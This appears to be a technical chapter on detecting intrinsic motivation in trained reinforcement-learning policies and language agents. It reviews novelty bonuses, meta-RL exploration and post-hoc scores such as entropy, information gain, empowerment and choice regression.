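To judge whether a policy explores for its own sake, a tester should begin with the training record: the reward code, settings and logs. Reading it takes little work and may rule out an explanation before anyone runs the policy. For instance, a policy that never received a novelty bonus cannot have picked up a habit of exploring from one. The record will rarely be enough to decide, because a bonus may have no lasting effect on the policy and task reward alone can teach a policy to explore. Five questions are worth asking.

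| Question | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Did the training reward include a bonus? | The reward code, including any learned reward model | A bonus can leave a habit or a preference behind |
| Had it faded by the end? | The logged size of $\beta \, r_{int}$ beside $r_{ext}$ | A bonus that persists can pull the final policy away from the task |
| Did the policy have memory? | The network type, the context length, and when memory resets | Without memory, a policy can use what it finds only if the environment displays it |
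| Did tasks repeat? | How often the environment changed during training | Information pays only if it stays true long enough to use |
| How far ahead did training count reward? | The discount factors, within and between episodes | With a short horizon, training gives no credit for information that pays off later |

### Why most novelty bonuses fade

A count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ shrinks because the visit count $N$ can only grow. The reason is less obvious for information gain, but *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that it goes to zero. As the agent collects experience, its probability distribution over the possible rules of the environment concentrates on the true ones, so each further observation changes the distribution less. The value function computed with the bonus then converges to the value function for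 the task alone. The proof assumes that the initial distribution does not exclude the true rules and that the environment follows a fixed rule plus random noise.

The bonus can take a long time to fade. For one type of statistical model, Caron and colleagues derive a rate of $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of observed steps, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the environment's rule is. With $\alpha = 2$, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much experience when $d = 4$ and about 1,000 times as much when $d = 16$. A designer can therefore correctly describe a bonus as vanishing even if it was still large when training ended, so the logged values are better evidence than the formula.

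Prediction error may never fade if the environment is noisy. Suppose a maze contains a screen of random digits that gives a prediction-error bonus of 1 at every step, and a treasure that gives 1 point every 20 steps, or 0.05 per step. With $\beta = 0.1$, watching the screen adds 0.1 per step, so the policy that maximises the combined reward keeps the agent in front of it forever. If the designer instead based the bonus on the number of visits to the square in front of the screen, standing there would give less reward than the treasure from the fifth visit on.

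Some bonuses, such as potential shaping, can persist throughout training without changing the optimal policies. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for another special case, a task in which the agent reproduces a dictated sequence of tokens. Each additional correct token raises the task return and never lowers the total bonus, so the optimal policies are the same at every bonus weight. In the version with sparse rewards, this also requires a high enough discount factor. A large bonus that lasts to the end of training is therefore not proof of a changed policy, although a network that falls short of the optimum could still differ with and without the bonus.

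### Correcting for a bonus that persists

Designers usually choose $\beta$ by hand and keep it fixed, although the best balance may vary between tasks and during training, as *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The simplest correction is to reduce $\beta$ on a schedule. *ICPO* (2025) tested this on language models, with a bonus based on the model's own confidence, and found that every decay schedule did better than a constant weight. But the schedule has to be set before training, when nobody knows how long the agent will need to explore.

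Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, let the task reward determine the weight. They look for the policy with the highest combined return, subject to the condition that it earns as much task reward as the best policy trained for the task alone:

$$\max_{\pi} J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

Here $J_E$ is the expected return from task reward and $J_{E+I}$ is the expected return from both rewards together. Since the right-hand side of the condition is unknown, their algorithm, EIPO, trains two policies. The first learns from task reward only, and its performance sets a changing target for the second, which learns from $(1+\alpha)\, r_{ext} + r_{int}$, where $\alpha$ is now an adjustable weight. If the second policy earns less task reward than the first, $\alpha$ rises and the bonus counts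 for less; if it earns more, $\alpha$ falls.

A small grid world shows the problem that EIPO is meant to solve. The agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at a goal at the top, while coloured dots appear at random places along a corridor at the bottom. The dots are worth nothing, but their changing positions keep producing a bonus from random network distillation. The agent with a fixed bonus got distracted by the corridor and earned less than one with no bonus. The agent trained with EIPO earned the most. Its $\alpha$ fell for roughly the first half million steps, while the agent was still searching, and rose after about a million, once it had found the goal.

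Chen and colleagues then compared methods on 61 Atari games by estimating the probability that one method outscores another, where 0.5 means no difference. Random network distillation with a fixed weight scored 0.49 against an agent trained on task reward alone, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.52. The bonus helped in some games and hurt in others, with no overall advantage. EIPO scored 0.65 against the task-reward agent and 0.59 against an agent whose bonus decayed on a schedule. On the games where exploration is hardest, EIPO's average was only slightly higher than the best fixed-weight version's, and the difference was well within a very wide margin of error. The gains were also less consistent when the bonus came from the curiosity module.

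The correction protects the task score but does not remove the preference for novelty. Among all policies that earn the maximum task reward, the constrained objective still selects the one that collects the most bonus. A policy that satisfied this objective perfectly could open every door as long as doing so didn't reduce its task reward. In most games $\alpha$ rose during training, but in some, including *Carnival*, it fell, which gave the bonus more influence late in the run. A tester who learns that a designer used such a method should still ask for the final value of $\alpha$ and which of the two policies the designer kept.

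### Policies with a known bonus weight

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, designed a bonus that does not fade. Its main part is a count bonus that resets every episode, so the agent receives the full count bonus the first time it enters a room in a new episode, even if it has entered that room a thousand times before. They multiply this by a factor between 1 and 5, based on random network distillation, which reflects how unfamiliar the room is over the whole of training. As rooms become familiar, the factor falls to 1, which leaves the count bonus unchanged.

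*Never Give Up* (2020) acknowledges that a policy trained on the game score plus an exploration bonus, weighted by $\beta$, will always be partly driven by the bonus, and that this exploration is hard to turn off. A version with only one policy, trained at $\beta = 0.3$, scored −9.4 in *Pong*, where the same kind of agent without a bonus scores 21.0. The paper's solution is to train 32 policies in a single network, with an extra input that sets $\beta$ anywhere from 0, where the policy pursues only the score, to 0.3. At $\beta = 0$, this network scored 19.6 in *Pong*. *Agent57* (2020) also uses a family of policies indexed by bonus weight.

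Such families are useful for developing tests for intrinsic motivation, because the tester knows which reward shaped each policy. If a test cannot distinguish the $\beta = 0.3$ policy from the $\beta = 0$ policy in a game where they behave differently, a negative result on an unknown policy is very weak evidence that the policy lacks intrinsic motivation.

The results of a test depend heavily on the game. In *Q\*bert* and many other games, all the policies seem to converge on the same score-seeking behaviour whatever their $\beta$, so a test that finds no difference there may be right. In *Pitfall!* and *Beam Rider*, the policies at the two extremes of $\beta$ learned very different behaviour. *Montezuma's Revenge* is unusual because the exploratory policy got the higher *score*, since reaching the second level takes a long series of moves with delayed rewards. A tester who took a lower score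 as the sign of intrinsic motivation would pick the wrong policy in this game.

The two ends of the family also differ in their discount factors, which are 0.997 for $\beta = 0$ and 0.99 for $\beta = 0.3$, so the policy for $\beta = 0$ gives more weight to distant rewards. The two policies share most of their weights, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that learning from the bonus still interferes slightly with the score-seeking policy, which scored 533 in *Breakout* compared with 838 for an agent without a bonus. The network also receives the previous step's intrinsic reward as an input, even during evaluation, so a frozen copy can react directly to the novelty signal, unlike most frozen policies.

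The same work includes a clearer positive case, the *Random Disco Maze*, in which every episode takes place in a new maze whose walls change colour at each step, and there is no task reward. The agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack, often for dozens of steps, to reach unexplored parts. It cannot have explored as a means to task reward, though it may still have explored out of habit.

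A bonus can also produce skill at the task. The full agent, trained with no extrinsic reward, scored 383 in *Breakout*, where a human scores about 30. It learned to play well because staying alive longer exposed it to more new situations. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the training reward included the score.

### Exploration from task reward alone

A policy can learn to explore without any bonus through meta-reinforcement learning, in which it trains on many related tasks and uses its memory to adapt to each new one. If an agent faces three slot machines and does not know which is best, the policy that earns the most over many pulls will try them, remember the results and then settle on one. Theory predicts this behavior, and researchers had trained recurrent networks to do it years before *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025), which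 proposes three conditions for it to emerge. Tasks must repeat so that information stays useful, the agent must have memory, and training must give credit over a long enough horizon to connect early information with later reward.

They tested these conditions in two environments. One was a three-armed bandit, a choice between three slot machines with unknown odds. The other was *Frozen Lake*, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole and earns $1/t$ for arriving after $t$ steps. After each episode, the environment changed with probability $1/n$, so it stayed the same for a block of $n$ episodes on average.

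The agent was the 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.2, fine-tuned to estimate the value of each possible next action from a sequence of past actions, observations and rewards. It always took the action with the highest estimate, with no exploration bonus or deliberate randomness. The training data came entirely from random actions, so the agent did not choose its own experience while learning. The table gives its reward per block, scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and an agent that already knows the environment scores 1.

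| Setting | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: blocks of 30 episodes, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Blocks of 10 episodes | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Blocks of 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Blocks of 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |

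In the baseline setting, the bandit agent beat Thompson sampling, a well-known exploration method, which scored 0.614. When the environment changed once per episode on average, the agent's advantage over random play fell within the margin of error. Agents needed more memory when episodes were longer. The bandit agent still worked with a memory of 64 tokens but failed with 32, while the *Frozen Lake* agent had already lost most of its advantage at 256, because one attempt to cross the lake takes up much more memory.

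In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between episodes to zero, so rewards from later episodes did not count in training. In the bandit, the network then learned only to estimate the immediate reward of each arm. Surprisingly, it still tried different arms and performed about as well as before. In *Frozen Lake*, the reward dropped from 0.670 to 0.408 but stayed well above random play.

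They suggest that the network was doing something close to Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible value for each arm from its current beliefs, plays the arm with the highest draw, and updates its beliefs. The agent tries uncertain arms because they sometimes get a high draw. A network that outputs only its best estimate should not behave this way, but its estimates may vary irregularly with the details of a long history, and this variation could have the same effect as random draws. As evidence, they report that the actions varied widely between trials at first and became more uniform as experience accumulated. But each trial began with a different history of random actions, which may have caused the variation. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical account of the mechanism.

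Maximising the next reward may be a simpler explanation for part of the behaviour. Suppose the arms' chances of winning are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An untried arm then wins with probability 1/2, while an arm that has lost its only pull wins with probability 1/3. An agent that maximises only the next reward will therefore move to an untried arm after a loss, regardless of the information it would gain. After a win it would stay with the same arm, even if another were better, so this cannot explain all of the behaviour. But it shows that a policy can look exploratory even when training rewarded neither novelty nor information.

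### Why reward is a weak measure of exploration

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes without repeated tasks or memory. Their main evidence is reward, which they treat as the best measure of exploration, but it does not quite support this conclusion. If the environment changes after every episode, information from one episode is useless in the next, so an agent that explored every corner would score as badly as one that explored nothing. The fall in reward to 0.043 shows that exploration no longer increased reward, but an agent that valued information for its own sake might have kept exploring. Removing memory causes a similar problem, because an agent that cannot remember what it found will get little reward however much it explores.

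They also recorded where the agents went in one *Frozen Lake* grid over ten trials, and describe a broad early search that later narrows to efficient routes. The figures only partly fit that description. In the first three episodes, the agents spent 85% of their steps on the starting square and one square next to it, compared with about 73% from the eighth episode on. The agents also ended up in holes on 9% of steps at first, compared with 0.2% later. This looks at least as much like learning to avoid holes as searching for information. Some agents never found the goal, and some spent long stretches walking into walls.

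One alternative is to measure the information a policy collects. Viteri and colleagues propose comparing policies by how well the history one policy collects could replace the experience of following another. In the single-episode bandit, such a measure could show whether the agent still tried all the arms when it had nothing to gain from doing so.

### When the reward function is itself learned

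A training record can also list a reward that came to act as a novelty bonus although nobody wrote it as one. Singh and colleagues searched thousands of candidate reward functions to find the one that served an agent best over its lifetime. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) replaced the search with gradient descent. A recurrent network reads everything that has happened in an agent's lifetime and outputs a reward. The agent starts with random weights and learns from that reward alone. The method then adjusts the reward network so that the agent collects more *task* reward over its lifetime, and repeats this with new agents and new tasks.

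The learned reward is called intrinsic because it exists to help the agent learn. But the network receives past task rewards as input, so the reward is not intrinsic in the stricter sense of being computed without reference to the task.

In the *Empty Rooms* environment, an invisible goal stays in one place for an agent's lifetime of 200 episodes and moves for the next agent. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, then favoured going straight to it. A count bonus and the curiosity module also encouraged exploration, but they kept doing so after the agent had found the goal, which interfered with returning to it. The reward network had learned that there is only ever one goal, which the standard bonuses cannot represent.

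A second environment contained three objects, A, B and C, whose values changed from one lifetime to the next. A could be worth anything from −1 to 1, B was always worth zero or less, and C zero or more. The learned reward led the agent to try A and C in the first episodes, then return to whichever was better, and discouraged it from going to B throughout. In another version, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to penalise the object the agent currently preferred a few episodes before the swap, which made the agent's behaviour less fixed and helped it adapt.

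Zheng and colleagues also tested their design with parts removed. A reward network that saw only the current step did much worse than one that saw the whole lifetime. In the environments with objects, training the reward network for the return of a single episode did worse than training it for the return of the whole lifetime. Trying A may lose points in the current episode, so a short horizon penalises the attempt that would reveal whether A is worth having.

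If the reward came from a trained model, the absence of an exploration bonus in the settings file does not rule out a reward for novelty. The tester also has to run the reward model on familiar and unfamiliar states and compare the rewards it gives. A reward that stops favouring novelty once the goal is known should be less likely to produce a policy that seeks novelty in general than one that favours it throughout, though nobody has yet checked this on the trained agents.

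The same experiments suggest that, in later tests, a policy may fail in an altered environment simply because its skills do not transfer, whatever its motives. Zheng and colleagues compared their approach with RL² and MAML, which train a policy directly to adapt, without a learned reward. Policies from both methods did well from the start. New agents trained on the learned reward started with random behaviour, but they went on to outperform MAML and came close to RL². When the researchers reversed the controls, so that left became right and up became down, the RL² and MAML policies did badly, while new agents could still learn from the learned reward.

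### Language agents that learn to explore

Language agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many steps, often explore poorly after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) addresses this with LaMer, a method that trains the model across several episodes instead of one at a time, so that an early attempt can earn credit for what it makes possible later. The model also reflects on feedback from its attempts and adapts through its context, without changing its weights. LaMer improved performance over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, 14% on *MineSweeper* and 19% on *Webshop*, a simulated shopping task. The agents also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. Because the training rewards information for what it leads to, the natural first explanation is that such an agent explores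 as a means to task reward. Task performance alone cannot confirm this, for the same reason as in the bandit.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that current language agents are not curious. It defines a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions through interaction, chooses actions because they are likely to improve those predictions, and retains what it has learned beyond the context window. An agent like LaMer's would fail the last requirement if its lessons exist only in its context. That requirement seems too strict for judging motives, since a person who forgets by evening what she looked up in the morning may still have wanted to know it. The paper leaves open whether computation within the context could meet part of its standard.

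They do identify a source of apparent exploration that a tester can easily miss because it is outside the network. Developers often make a language model choose its words partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, or generate many answers and keep the best. Either practice produces varied behaviour from a policy that may have no tendency to investigate anything. Similarly, some designers let game-playing agents keep taking a small share of random actions. The tester should find these settings in the record and rerun the policy with the most probable action at every step, attributing any exploration that disappears to the sampling.

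## Scoring recorded behaviour against intrinsic objectives

After reading the training record, a tester can examine the finished policy's behaviour. The simplest way is to record that behaviour, calculate how much novelty, information and control the policy obtained, and compare the results with those of other agents. These quantities are called *intrinsic objectives*. Their formulas are similar to those of the bonuses that designers use in training, but the tester applies them afterwards and the policy never receives the result.

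Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) introduced the method in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* to compare intrinsic objectives without training a new agent for each one. They collected recordings once and computed every objective on them. The calculation needs little compute and no access to the policy's weights. But it only measures what a policy obtained, and a policy can encounter a lot of novelty while pursuing something else.

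### From recordings to scores

The tester first runs the frozen policy for many episodes and logs every observation, the action that followed and the next observation. The recordings need to be the same length for all agents in the comparison, because some scores grow with the number of steps. For example, a recording of 100 steps contains at most 100 different states, which limits how varied the behaviour can look.

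The next step is to group the observations into countable states, since raw video frames hardly ever repeat. Matusch and colleagues converted each image to greyscale, shrank it to 8 by 8 pixels and rounded each pixel's brightness to one of four levels. Images that were identical after this processing counted as the same state. For each game, they set the brightness thresholds using the recordings of all agents combined, so that a given image fell into the same state whichever agent had seen it.

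The tester then builds a table of counts $N(s,a,s')$, the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ and arrived in state $s'$. All three scores come from this table.

*Entropy* measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits over states. If $p(s)$ is the share of visits that went to state $s$, then

$$H = -\sum_s p(s) \ln p(s)$$

Suppose a policy makes 100 room visits in a four-room maze. If 70 are to one room and 10 to each of the others, the entropy of the visits, calculated with the natural logarithm, is 0.94 nats. If 25 are to each room, it is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four rooms.

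*Information gain* has several estimators. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, use a simple one in which trying action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N(s,a)$ times is worth $\ln(1+N(s,a))$, so each repetition adds less than the one before. Over a first episode, the gain per step is

$$IG = \frac{\sum_{s,a} \ln(1+N(s,a))}{\sum_{s,a} N(s,a)}$$

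A policy in a room with four buttons makes 40 presses. It gains 0.09 per press if it always presses the same button and 0.24 if it presses each button ten times.

Matusch and colleagues used a more elaborate estimator. For every state and action, they first assumed that all possible transition probabilities were equally plausible, then updated this belief on the recorded transitions and measured how much the uncertainty had shrunk. They counted each distinct transition only once, reasoning that their games were nearly deterministic and that a repeated transition teaches an agent little.

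*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential from effective *empowerment*. Potential empowerment is the channel capacity, the most control that any way of choosing actions could give. It is 2 bits if the four buttons have four different effects, and 1.58 bits if two of them do the same thing, leaving three effects. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and outcomes under the agent's actual policy. A policy that always presses the same button has 0 bits. With three effects, a policy that presses all four buttons equally often has 1.5 bits, because the duplicated effect occurs half the time.

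Neither potential nor effective empowerment alone describes a preference for control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that potential empowerment depends on the state, the environment's rules and the available actions, but not on the policy. A tester can still check whether the policy spends its time in states where potential empowerment is high. Effective empowerment depends on the policy, but it can be misleading for expert policies. A policy that always takes a single best action in each state has zero effective empowerment, even if it stays in the states with the most options.

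The last step is to compute the same scores for reference agents, because an entropy of 1.2 nats is hard to interpret without knowing what other agents score in the same maze. Useful references are an agent that acts at random, one trained on extrinsic reward alone and one trained on an intrinsic bonus alone. The random agent is easy to overlook, but it can score very high in environments where any movement changes the view.

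### Why a task-driven policy can score as high as a curious one

Suppose the four rooms form a ring. A courier policy earns a point for each parcel it carries from the first room to the third, and one-way doors force it to go all the way round to get back. After 25 laps it has visited each room 25 times, so the entropy of its room visits is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four rooms. A curious policy that always heads for the room it has not seen for longest would walk the same laps and get the same score.

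If both policies take the same actions, their tables of counts are identical, so any score computed from the tables will be the same for both, whatever the formula. The tester needs a situation in which the two would act differently, such as the same ring without parcels.

A curious policy can also get a low score. If the first room contains a complicated machine, the policy might make 70 of its 100 visits to that room to learn how the machine works. The entropy of its visits would be 0.94 nats, well below the courier's.

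### Scores in Atari games and Minecraft

Matusch and colleagues recorded 26 pairs of agents and environments over about 2.1 billion steps. Seven agents played each of the Atari games *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. One did nothing, one acted at random, and one learned from task reward alone through PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The other four used either the curiosity module or random network distillation, each with and without task reward. The five agents that did not use the curiosity module also played a *Minecraft* task that rewards collecting wood.

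They compared each score with the task reward and with human similarity, measured as the number of states that both the agent and human players reached divided by the number that either reached.

| Objective | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Task reward correlated with human similarity at 0.67. Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic objectives may be a better guide than typical task rewards for building agents that behave like human players.

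These correlations depend heavily on the agent that did nothing, which comes last on almost every measure. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the correlation between entropy and human similarity is 0.83 across all seven agents, but about 0.05 when recalculated from the published scores without the inactive agent. In *Seaquest*, it drops from 0.89 to 0.62. The scores easily distinguish active agents from inactive ones, but there is much less evidence that they rank active agents correctly, and testers will nearly always be testing active agents.

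The scores of individual agents are more useful for judging motives because we know what each agent's training rewarded. These are the results for *Seaquest*, in which the player steers a submarine, fights off sharks and rescues divers.

| Training reward | Task reward per step | Entropy (nats) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.15 | 12.4 | 0.61 |
| Task only | 0.76 | 12.7 | 0.87 |
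| Task and random network distillation | 1.10 | 15.7 | 0.60 |
| Task and curiosity module | 1.74 | 14.6 | 0.68 |
| Random network distillation only | 0.14 | 17.0 | 0.40 |
| Curiosity module only | 0.18 | 16.7 | 0.40 |

Entropy works well in *Seaquest*. The two agents trained only on a bonus score highest, followed by those trained on both a bonus and task reward, and the agent trained only on the task scores barely above random. Empowerment gives almost the reverse order. The task-trained agent scores highest, according to Matusch and colleagues, because most meaningful actions in the game are tied to reward. A tester who took high effective empowerment as a sign that a policy values control would therefore pick the only trained agent that never received a bonus.

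Even entropy does not give this order in every game. In *Breakout*, the agent trained on task reward and random network distillation scored 15.0, slightly less than the 15.1 of the agent trained on task reward alone. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent trained on task reward and the curiosity module scored 7.1, just below the random agent's 7.2. In *Minecraft*, the random agent had the highest entropy and information gain, probably because turning the camera at random produces many different images. It also had the lowest empowerment of the active agents, so the combination of scores would have identified it as random.

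Entropy and information gain had a correlation of 0.95, so high scores on both provide little more evidence than a high score on one.

### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Lidayan and colleagues applied the method to people as well as agents. They used *Crafter*, a two-dimensional game modelled on *Minecraft*, in which players look for food and water, collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some activities depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal. They analysed data from 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score.

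The researchers also trained three kinds of agent, with 13 copies of each, for a million steps. One, NovelD, received a bonus based on random network distillation for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. Another, APT, received a reward for the entropy of its observations. The third received an extrinsic reward of 1 point the first time it reached each achievement in an episode, such as collecting wood, with small adjustments for gaining or losing health.

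The NovelD agents scored higher than the extrinsically trained agents only on information gain. The preprint of *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) described the two groups' entropy and empowerment as comparable. This is the courier problem in a real experiment. Agents that learned to collect achievements ended up with about as much variety and control as agents trained to seek novelty.

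With 13 agents in each group, the comparison could have missed a small difference. The agents also received the extrinsic reward for each achievement only once per episode, which encouraged them to do many different things. An extrinsic reward for repeating one activity might well have produced lower entropy. But many real tasks do require variety, so a tester can't assume that pursuing the task makes a policy's behaviour monotonous.

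The APT agents had the lowest scores of the trained agents on all three objectives, including entropy, which they were trained to increase. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the agents and the researchers defined states differently. To compute the scores, the researchers reduced each state to the object in front of the player, the contents of the inventory and any improvement in health, food, water or energy, and they left out movement. The agents estimated entropy from much more detailed observations, in which a change in the position of a few trees makes a new state, so an agent can reach many new states without ever making a tool.

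If this explanation is right, the APT agents did seek variety, but the researchers' score mostly did not measure the kind they sought. APT may instead have learned badly in this game, and the published comparison is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Either way, a low score does not show that a policy lacks the corresponding motive. Before drawing conclusions from a low score, the tester should recompute it with states grouped the way the policy's observations distinguish them.

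The human scores are similarly ambiguous. The adults scored higher than all of the trained agents on all three objectives, though nobody had rewarded them. They may have been more curious, but they also already knew that trees give wood and that axes cut trees. The children tried about as many combinations of states and actions as the adults but made less progress, perhaps because they were worse at guessing which actions would work.

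Skill can also raise scores in language agents. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated effective empowerment from recorded text interactions and found that it correlated strongly with average task performance in simple games and in web browsing and tool use. When they made the games harder, by adding boxes to a grid or discs to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the agents' empowerment fell relative to the theoretical maximum, and so did their reward. They propose empowerment as a measure of general capability that needs no hand-made goals. This link with capability is a reason for caution when testing for motives, because any expert policy should be expected to score well.

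### Regression on single choices

A total over a whole recording hides the moments when the policy had to choose between two options. Choice regression examines these moments individually to find which quantities predict the policy's choice.

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, used it on 29,493 people who played the online game *Little Alchemy 2*. A player starts with four elements (water, fire, earth and air) and tries to combine them two at a time. New elements stay in the player's inventory permanently and can be used in further combinations. For example, fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup. The game has 720 elements, and 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. Players were not paid. They made an average of 158 attempts and ended with 51 elements.

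Brändle and colleagues wanted to know whether players preferred combinations that would open up further possibilities. They defined the empowerment of an element as the number of different elements that it can help to make. Human leads to 83 others, while alien leads only to UFO. This is a count of future options and not a channel capacity, though the idea is the same. As a rival explanation they used uncertainty, which is high for elements that a player has rarely tried:

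$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{t_e + 1}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of attempts so far and $t_e$ is the number of times the player has used element $e$.

Players do not know the full list of working combinations, so using the true empowerment values would assume knowledge they lack. The researchers therefore trained neural networks on part of the list to predict, from the words' meanings, which combinations would work and what they would make. They used only predictions for combinations the networks had not been trained on.

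For each combination a player chose, the researchers randomly drew another that the player could have chosen from the same inventory. They then fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two. Leaving out the control variables, it has the form

$$P(\text{chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_E \, \Delta E + w_U \, \Delta U)}}$$

where $\Delta E$ and $\Delta U$ are the differences in empowerment and uncertainty, and the weights $w_E$ and $w_U$ show how much each one matters. The estimates were 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. With equal uncertainty, an advantage of one unit in empowerment would raise the probability of a choice from 50% to about 59%.

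A combination that fails cannot lead to anything, so players who only wanted their next attempt to succeed would also seem to prefer empowerment. To check this, Brändle and colleagues matched each successful choice with a successful alternative and each failure with a failure. The weight on empowerment, now based on the true list of combinations, was 0.08, which is small but clearly above zero. Players also strongly tended to reuse elements they had just used, and controlling for this left the weight on empowerment at 0.40. The uncertainty result is less secure, because the method could not fully distinguish a preference for uncertainty from random choice.

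Players were also more likely to continue after discovering empowering elements, and more likely to stop after a recent success. Their choice to continue or stop resembles the free-choice measure in psychology, since they could leave the game whenever they liked.

A regression weight reveals little about why someone made a choice. In one of two follow-up experiments, 97 participants played *Tiny Alchemy*, a simplified version of the game, and received ten cents for each element they discovered. The weight on empowerment was 0.30, and Brändle and colleagues note that paid participants behaved much like unpaid players. But for someone paid per element, an element that leads to 83 others is a means to money. Even unpaid players may have valued such elements as a way to fill their inventories. The weight shows that players took future options into account, but it would be positive whether they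 cared about the options themselves or about what the options would bring.

In *Tiny Pixels*, another 98 participants played with the same hidden rules and payment, but the elements had scrambled pictures and meaningless names. The weight on empowerment dropped to −0.05. These participants presumably wanted money as much as the others, but they could not tell which elements were promising. A weight near zero may therefore mean that an agent cannot recognise a quantity it would otherwise pursue. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) later applied a similar regression to language models in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*.

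The method is easy to adapt to a trained policy, and extrinsic reward can be included as another predictor. Suppose a policy repeatedly chooses between a door it has already used and one it has not. It takes the new door 70% of the time when both routes earn the same number of points, and half the time when the new door earns 1 point less. In the regression, the weight on novelty is then $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and the weight on each point is also 0.85. The ratio of the two weights is 1, so a new room influences the policy's choices as much as 1 point does.

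The amount of reward the agent gives up for novelty measures intrinsic motivation only if the predictor for extrinsic reward includes everything the new room might lead to. If new rooms sometimes contain hidden treasure and the tester has counted only the treasure in view, the regression will attribute to novelty choices the agent made in the hope of finding more treasure. The calculation also needs cases where novelty and reward favour different choices. For the courier on its ring, the next room is always both the least recently visited and the most rewarding, so no amount of data could separate the two weights.

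### Choices that change the result

How states are grouped probably matters most. Song and colleagues note that simple counting fails for text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as two states. A policy could then appear to explore just because the environment varies its wording. They use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with the same meaning end up close together. In games simple enough to compute the true values, their estimates agreed well with those values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

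Another alternative to counting is to train a model that predicts the environment. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) computes information gain after each step by comparing such a model's estimates of the hidden state before and after the new observation. The paper uses this as a training reward, but a tester could apply it to recordings. The result would describe what the tester's model learned from the recording, but a frozen policy without memory learns nothing during the episode, however informative its behaviour is to an observer.

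The choice of formula can reverse a result. When Matusch and colleagues computed information gain from raw transition counts instead of counting each distinct transition once, its correlation with task reward changed from 0.49 to −0.44 and its correlation with human similarity from 0.79 to −0.36. Using logarithms or square roots of the counts gave positive correlations close to those from counting each distinct transition once. They had a sensible reason for choosing that version, but they also preferred it because it worked better on their data. A tester should choose the formula before scoring the unknown policy, ideally after trying it on agents whose training rewards are known.

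The scores also depend on when the behaviour was recorded. Matusch and colleagues scored everything an agent did from its first training step to its last. Lidayan and colleagues used 25 episodes spread evenly over training, and for the first quarter of training their agents took a large but shrinking share of actions at random. Such scores reflect learning as much as the finished policy. To judge an expert policy, the tester needs new recordings made after training, with the weights frozen.

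Even then, the tester has to decide when to start the counts. If they start at zero with the first new recording, every room is treated as new, although the policy may have entered it thousands of times in training. If they carry over between episodes, a room is soon treated as familiar. For a policy whose memory resets between episodes, the tester should restart the counts at the start of each episode, to match what the policy can remember.

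Empowerment depends on how many steps ahead the tester looks. Matusch and colleagues and Lidayan and colleagues both looked one step ahead. Lidayan and colleagues justify this by noting that most meaningful changes in *Crafter* take one step. In other environments, looking one step ahead misses a lot. In a maze, for example, picking up a key may change almost nothing about the next step but open half the maze later. Looking further ahead by trying every sequence of actions quickly becomes impractical, because four actions give over a million ten-step sequences.

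Garg and colleagues avoid this by learning a fixed number of distinct skills and measuring how well the agent's future state reveals which skill it is following. Their method estimates potential empowerment over long horizons and needs only recordings from an unknown policy. They developed it to help agents explore and have not tested it for detecting motives. A tester could use it to map which parts of an environment offer the most control, then check whether the policy spends more time there than the reference agents do.

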